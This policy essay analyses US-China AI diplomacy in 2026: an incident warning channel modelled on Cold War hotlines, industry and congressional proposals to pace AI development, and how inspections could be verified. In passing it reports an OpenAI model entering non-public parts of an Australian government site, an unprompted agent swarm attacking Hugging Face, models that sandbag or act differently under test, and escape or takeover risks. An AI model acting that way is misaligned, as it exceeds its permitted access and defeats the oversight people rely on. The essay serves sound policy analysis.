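Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the published texts set no threshold for alerts. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, American officials could reasonably have argued that nothing serious had happened, but Chinese officials who saw the intrusion in their logs might have thought an American intelligence agency was responsible.

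Washington can also warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear about the June intrusion until September. A channel between two governments is of little use if the company involved takes three months to report an incident. For the channel to work quickly, each government would have to require its own developers to report incidents to it within hours or days.

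The channel is better suited to incidents involving closed models than to misuse of open-weight ones. If a closed model escapes an American company's control, the company can investigate, shut it down and tell officials what it did. The developer of a Chinese open-weight model can do little of this if criminals misuse it. Bessent said in November that attackers were already using dangerous Chinese models, and a warning channel would do little to stop them.

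The rules for what happens after an alert affect whether anyone sends one. Suppose a government learns that a model built by one of its companies has broken into a network in the other country. Admitting it has a cost, c, which includes embarrassment, lawsuits and the secrets that the other side might learn. If the government stays silent, there is a probability d that the other side traces the intrusion anyway and mistakes it for an attack, which would cost m. Looking only at its own interests, the government should send a warning if

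dm > c.

If m is 100 and c is 20, it should warn when the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If a promise by the other government not to punish honest reports reduced c to 5, it should warn when the chance is above 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative. The Soviet response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster followed this pattern. Moscow said nothing for two days and admitted the accident after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. An AI intrusion may be much harder to trace than a radioactive cloud, so governments may be more tempted to keep quiet.

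A government could also abuse a promise not to punish by attacking on purpose and then reporting an accident. The two sides would need to agree on what evidence an alert should include, such as logs of what the model did, but those logs could reveal how the developer trains or tests its models.

### The 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that news reports quickly compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was in fact a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when war seemed possible on any day, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages to President Kennedy took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. The two governments signed a memorandum the following June, and the line opened on August 30, 1963.

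The memorandum specified the route of the cable, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and it made each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly. It did not define an emergency. Operators tested the line every hour. They encrypted messages with random keys that they used only once, so neither country had to reveal its best codes to the other.

The line's first real use came during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft on radar could otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The AI channel is meant for similar situations, in which one side can see what has happened but doesn't know the reason.

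The hotline shows that an agreement to warn of incidents can work without defining them. But Johnson already knew he was in a crisis and that Soviet forces were watching. An AI incident may begin unnoticed inside a company, and the first officials to learn of it may be technical staff with no authority to call Beijing. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

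In September 1971, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This agreement is a closer model for AI than the hotline because it settles two of the open questions: what triggers a warning and what the sender must do next. An AI version might require a government to report any model that has copied itself outside its developer's control, and to help shut it down.

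### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. The navies agreed on rules in May 1972. Ships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side's ships. Commanders would give several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and officers from the two navies would meet every year to discuss complaints. By common estimates, serious incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s, though a general improvement in relations may have contributed. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that improvement.

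The agreement worked partly because captains could see whether the other side was complying. If a Soviet ship broke the rules, an American one could do the same the next week. Both navies also faced the danger regularly, and the rules did not restrict how many ships either country built. Professionals ran the system without asking presidents to announce anything.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI channel, 2026 |
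|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | A nuclear crisis | Frequent collisions and near misses | No crisis between the two countries |
| Published rules | Technical details, but no threshold for use | Specific manoeuvres and signals | None |
| Who runs it | Operators at fixed terminals | The two navies | Not announced |
| Can each side see whether the other complies? | Yes, through constant tests | Yes, from its own ships | Mostly no |
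| Regular contact | Hourly | Yearly | One known exchange, before the channel was agreed |

Like both older arrangements, the AI channel has the advantage of not limiting what either country may build. The two governments could add other advantages without great expense. They need only decide to staff the channel and send regular test messages, and technical experts could meet every few months. Making incidents visible to the other side would be harder. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model for a day and then regained it, American officials might never find out that Beijing had failed to report the incident.

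China and the United States already have agreements on encounters at sea. They have held military talks on maritime safety since 1998 and began adopting rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft in 2014. The two militaries reviewed those rules in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, while their presidents were in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

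However, the two countries have a poor record of communicating in crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

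One reason for Beijing's reluctance is that Chinese officials object to any American surveillance near their coast. Some have compared safety rules for such flights to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Officials might similarly see an AI warning line as letting Washington keep racing to develop AI with less fear of the consequences. Beijing agreed to the line anyway, perhaps because Chinese developers are racing too.

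### The record in wider forums

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries develop AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither covered military uses.

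Agreement has been rarer since then.

| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the first summit on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored |
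| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
| Blueprint from the second military summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Statement from the AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Document from the third military summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these documents is legally binding, so refusing to sign reflected principle or politics more than the burden of complying. China has signed statements on civilian AI but mostly not those on military AI after 2023. The United States promoted its own rules for military AI and supported the civilian statements under Biden, but it has withdrawn from both kinds under Trump. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, and it has since asked the G20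 not to govern the technology.

China has used the American withdrawal to present itself as the defender of open cooperation. When a reporter asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service (2026). China has also built its own groups, such as the 28 partnerships it announced in Shanghai, though it presents them as open.

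The US government distrusts wider forums, which makes its talks with China more important than they appear. American officials who refuse to discuss AI safety at the United Nations have agreed to discuss it with China. Other countries are not part of these talks, although an escaped model could reach their networks just as easily.

### Shared danger or empty promises

These agreements can be read as cooperation between two countries that have begun to see a common danger. The best evidence is that the Trump administration asked for the warning system. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax that same month, and his advisers reject international control of the technology, so they had no ideological reason to want one. A plausible reason is fear of an incident that neither government intended and that one of them might mistake for an attack.

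The agreements also had uses that didn't depend on either leader fearing AI. Both presidents wanted a successful summit, and an AI dialogue was easier to announce than a settlement over chips or Taiwan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

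Sceptics can point out that neither government has given anything up, since no developer has to delay a model and no army has to withdraw a weapon. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 why a rival may learn little from such promises, even in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a government that intends to race gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races. A government therefore gains by promising to pause, whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

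This criticism is much stronger against the promise on military AI than against the incident channel. A government that secretly let software choose its targets could gain a military advantage while its rival held back, and outsiders could not tell from watching the weapon whether a person had approved the shot. But a government that warns of a real accident wants the other side to believe the truth. Washington can benefit from the channel without verifying that Beijing will use it, just as the hotline needed no inspectors.

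Some American experts want to build on this difference. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution event in October at which Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers in both countries need this knowledge, and sharing it reveals less than sharing a model would. It still carries some risk, because a better test can also help a developer train a stronger model.

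James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because he thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate it. He preferred discussions of standards and principles. Sheehan expected something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. The report lists two modest hopes for the November meeting, a structured and continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. By early December there was no public sign of either beyond the September announcement. The 1963 hotline had gone into operation within the same number of weeks after it was agreed.

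The delay may only mean that the Miami summit has become the new deadline. Chan argued that Chinese officials can't begin serious talks without approval from the top, which Xi has now given. On the evidence so far, the two governments recognise a shared danger but have done very little about it. Appointing staff or agreeing on a threshold would be better evidence of cooperation than another statement about human control, and an early report of an embarrassing accident would be better still. Binding limits on AI development would demand much more, because each country would lose by keeping its promise if the other secretly broke it.

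## Calls to slow AI development and the argument that China would not

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said AI development should slow down. Their proposals, and a stricter one from Congress, all met the objection that Chinese developers would carry on and overtake American ones.

### What the proposals would limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei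 fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware.

By "pacing" he doesn't mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but would take time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
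2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had disagreed with it two days earlier.

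Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slow down more than that, he expects China to pull ahead and perhaps dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit could be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

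On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only as safeguards improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman ask every frontier laboratory to make this commitment, and Chinese laboratories would have to be included. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for international standards with the United States in the lead, a request that is harder to make of China than of Britain.

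OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested defining the limit by a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text before it is trained to follow instructions. A lower loss means better predictions. Under his plan, laboratories would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, so a laboratory in either country could respect the limit and still improve its models quickly in that stage.

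The proposal that goes furthest is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale.

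Sanders and Casar's bill would impose the American ban without waiting for China, while the new department sought international agreements with the State Department's help. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without such an agreement. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may help the bill in the new Congress, but President Trump, who still describes AI as a race to be won, could veto it.

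### "If we slow, China wins"

*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the objection in its title. As an argument against any slowdown, the objection depends on four premises: China is racing for the same thing as the United States, it is close enough to overtake the United States, the lead is decisive, and no agreement could be verified.

The first premise is doubtful for the Chinese government, whose published plans focus on spreading AI through the economy. It is stronger for companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose leaders say they want AGI. A company doesn't need a national programme behind it to catch up with rivals that have stopped, so the argument could hold even if only the companies are pursuing AGI. But if Beijing isn't committed to a race, it may be easier to persuade it to accept a limit.

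On the second premise, Chinese models are only four to eight months behind. But Trump makes the argument while also claiming that the United States is ahead "by a lot", and if that is true, the country has room to slow down. Following is also easier than leading. Some Chinese developers have allegedly trained their models on the answers of American ones, and they would have less to learn from if the American models stopped improving. To overtake, they would need to do more of the research themselves, with about a sixth of the compute. Amodei himself wrote in January that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

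Whether a lead in AI would be decisive depends on the kind of lead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, notes that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more robots, factories and trained engineers. Having the top-ranked model doesn't by itself enable a country to produce drones. A lead would be decisive if it gave one side a specific advantage, such as the ability to break into the other's weapons systems in ways the other could neither detect nor repair. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

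This criticism is strong if the lead amounts to a few months of ordinary progress. It is weaker if full recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group describes as not yet possible but perhaps near, turns a small lead into a large one. The third premise therefore depends on the same event that the proposed speed limits are meant to prevent. A government that accepts this premise has a reason to fear falling behind, but it has an equally good reason to want both countries to stop before that event occurs.

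Even if the first three premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the United States shouldn't slow down by more than its lead unless China slows down too. They don't rule out a safety rule that delays development by a few weeks.

### The race as an argument against regulation

American politicians have often opposed AI regulation on the grounds that it would help China get ahead. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The ban did not become law. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that February that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that if each country drops its safeguards because it expects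 the other to, both become less safe and neither gains a lasting advantage.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

Abiri disputes the first claim by citing a performance gap that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps on easy tests are poor evidence, and the American lead still exists when measured in months. But China has matched most individual American advances within a year, so the United States stays ahead only by continually making new ones. Permanently losing safeguards would be a large sacrifice for a lead that has to be continually renewed.

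On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Cars are a distant comparison. China's own AI rules are a better test:

- Since March 2022, companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms.
- Since January 2023, rules on synthetic media have covered deepfakes.
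- Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have had to meet content and security requirements.
- Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

China, which Americans cite as a reason not to regulate AI, has itself regulated AI for years, and Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier throughout this period. This is good evidence against the claim that any binding rule would make a country lose the AI race.

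China's existing rules don't show that every AI rule would be a light burden on developers. The 2023 measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they put little restraint on training. Beijing also softened them before they took effect: the draft required developers to guarantee that training data was truthful, while the final version asked developers to take effective measures to improve the data. Chinese regulators evidently worried about slowing their companies too. A compulsory waiting period before a developer could use its best model for research would be a heavier burden than any of these rules.

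The limited American steps so far would cause little delay. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of both measures using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. If developers kept to the waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that neither measure would use up much of a six-month lead.

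### Loss of control as a danger to both countries

Abiri's third assumption, that speed brings safety, fails most clearly if developers cannot control what they build. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence. As in earlier arms races, a country may lose the race, and the race may cause a war. The third danger, which is new, is that people in every country could lose control of the future to the AI itself.

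Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself above all others. If the superintelligence escaped control, the AI would instead be above every state, including the one that built it. For Beijing, an uncontrolled American system could be as bad as an obedient one, and Washington has the same reason to fear a Chinese accident. Because winning the race doesn't remove this danger, loss of control is the best candidate for a security problem that neither country can solve alone.

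A slowdown limited to democracies reduces only part of the danger. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a catastrophic failure of control would affect everyone, including people outside Amodei's coalition. A coalition would still help, because American companies are the closest to superintelligence and more careful work by them would remove the most immediate source of an accident.

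Amodei opposes a Chinese lead partly because he expects Chinese projects to run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are "carefully preventing". That contrast is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, where he blames an American company's agents for the attack that changed his mind and reports milder incidents at Anthropic. The known record gives little reason to think that an American laboratory would keep control of its AI where a Chinese one would lose it.

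The United States and China can face the same danger from AI without agreeing on how serious it is. Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, and in 2024 Chinese standards officials listed loss of control among AI's possible risks. Neither statement shows how much growth or military strength Beijing would give up to avoid it. Trump, who has called fears about AI a hoax, may be willing to give up even less.

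### Slowing China to make room for an American slowdown

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But by his own rule, a slowdown can last only as long as the American lead over China, which is four to eight months. One way to allow a longer slowdown is to extend that lead by slowing China. So in his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

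The arithmetic is simple. Suppose American developers are T months from a dangerous level of ability at today's pace, and Chinese developers are L months further back. The Americans take D extra months for safety, and the Chinese advance at a fraction v of today's pace. The Americans still arrive first, or at the same time, if

v ≤ (T + L) / (T + D).

The table assumes that T is 12 months and L is 6.

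| Extra time for safety (D) | Fastest Chinese pace that preserves the lead |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 129% of today's |
| 6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 50% |
| 60 months | 25% |

Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day waiting period to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is short enough for the United States to stay ahead with its present lead. Amodei's delay of one to two years would require China to slow by a quarter to a half. In Rhodium Group's account of the reasoning, if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Strict enforcement of chip controls could double the American advantage in compute in 2027, but nobody knows how much that would slow Chinese research.

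Chinese critics see a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to contain it. The Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Scholars at Fudan University had already questioned the gap between AI companies' safety claims and their commercial interests. Americans would probably react the same way if Huawei's chief executive proposed limits on Nvidia in the name of safety.

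So far, though, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi met Trump in November, three days after the United States announced its rule on rented computing. But their talks have required very little trust. A limit on training would require much more, and Beijing would have to accept it from a country still trying to hold back China's industry.

Washington could also offer to relax export controls in return for inspections, which would give Beijing a reason to agree. Amodei's second essay rules this out by recommending talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would seem to gain little from accepting limits on those terms, apart from a lower risk of disaster.

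Lifland would reverse the order, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could build, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. The United States would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

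Under this plan, the United States would use up its lead before knowing whether China would agree. With a lead of six months, Washington would have about that long to get an agreement. The order Amodei proposes avoids that risk but makes agreement less likely, and it could frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on how long the safety work will take. The United States can manage without China's consent if a few months are enough, but if the work takes years, tighter controls alone are unlikely to provide enough time.

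### What inspectors could verify

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". What inspectors could check under such an agreement would depend on the limits it set.

| Limit on | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Manufacturers' records, serial numbers, visits | Smuggled chips and undeclared production |
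| Data-centre power | Satellite images, grid connections, meters | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Size of training runs | Computer logs and saved copies of the model | Training split among sites or disguised as other work |
| A model's abilities | Tests on the model itself | Models that the developer hides, or that perform badly on purpose |
| Research methods | Interviews and access to staff | Ideas, and code small enough to carry away |

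Large data centres are the easiest to find. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a centre with 100,000 chips draws 150 to 200 megawatts and needs a substation and extensive cooling. A secret site with 5,000 chips would draw only 7.5 to 10 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, but it would take five years to do what the larger centre does in three months.

That safety margin shrinks as research improves. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, the same secret job would take less than seven months after two years. A limit on compute would have to tighten every year to have the same effect. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so measuring compute alone misses it.

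Counting chips requires a reliable starting figure, which doesn't exist for China. Estimates of smuggled chips differ by hundreds of thousands. Export controls may make the count harder, because they push Chinese companies towards domestic chips that don't appear in American companies' records.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A developer could save copies of a model throughout its training, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to check whether they led from one copy to the next. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of the stretches, checking 100 would have a 63 percent chance of exposing this, and checking 300 would have a 95 percent chance. But this works only on training that the developer has declared. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to hide because much of it consists of a model producing answers, just as it does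 when serving customers.

The greatest difficulty may be that inspectors learn too much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of close outside access to a frontier laboratory. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Both organizations are American, and Anthropic had invited METR in. The Chinese government would want to see that evidence before trusting the conclusions, but Anthropic would be less willing to share it with that government than with anyone else.

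Some useful information is less sensitive. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Both governments could ask their developers for the same figures, although each would still have to trust the figures the other provided. Some Chinese figures are easier to check because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. When they release the version of a model that has only learned to predict text, anyone can measure its loss, while outsiders have to trust OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures.

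The United States and China could verify a limit on very large data centres fairly well for a few years, and a secret project that mattered would have to be either large or slow. The claim that no agreement could be verified is therefore too strong. A ban on using AI to improve AI would be much harder to verify, because that work happens inside ordinary research, on computers that both countries would want to keep running.
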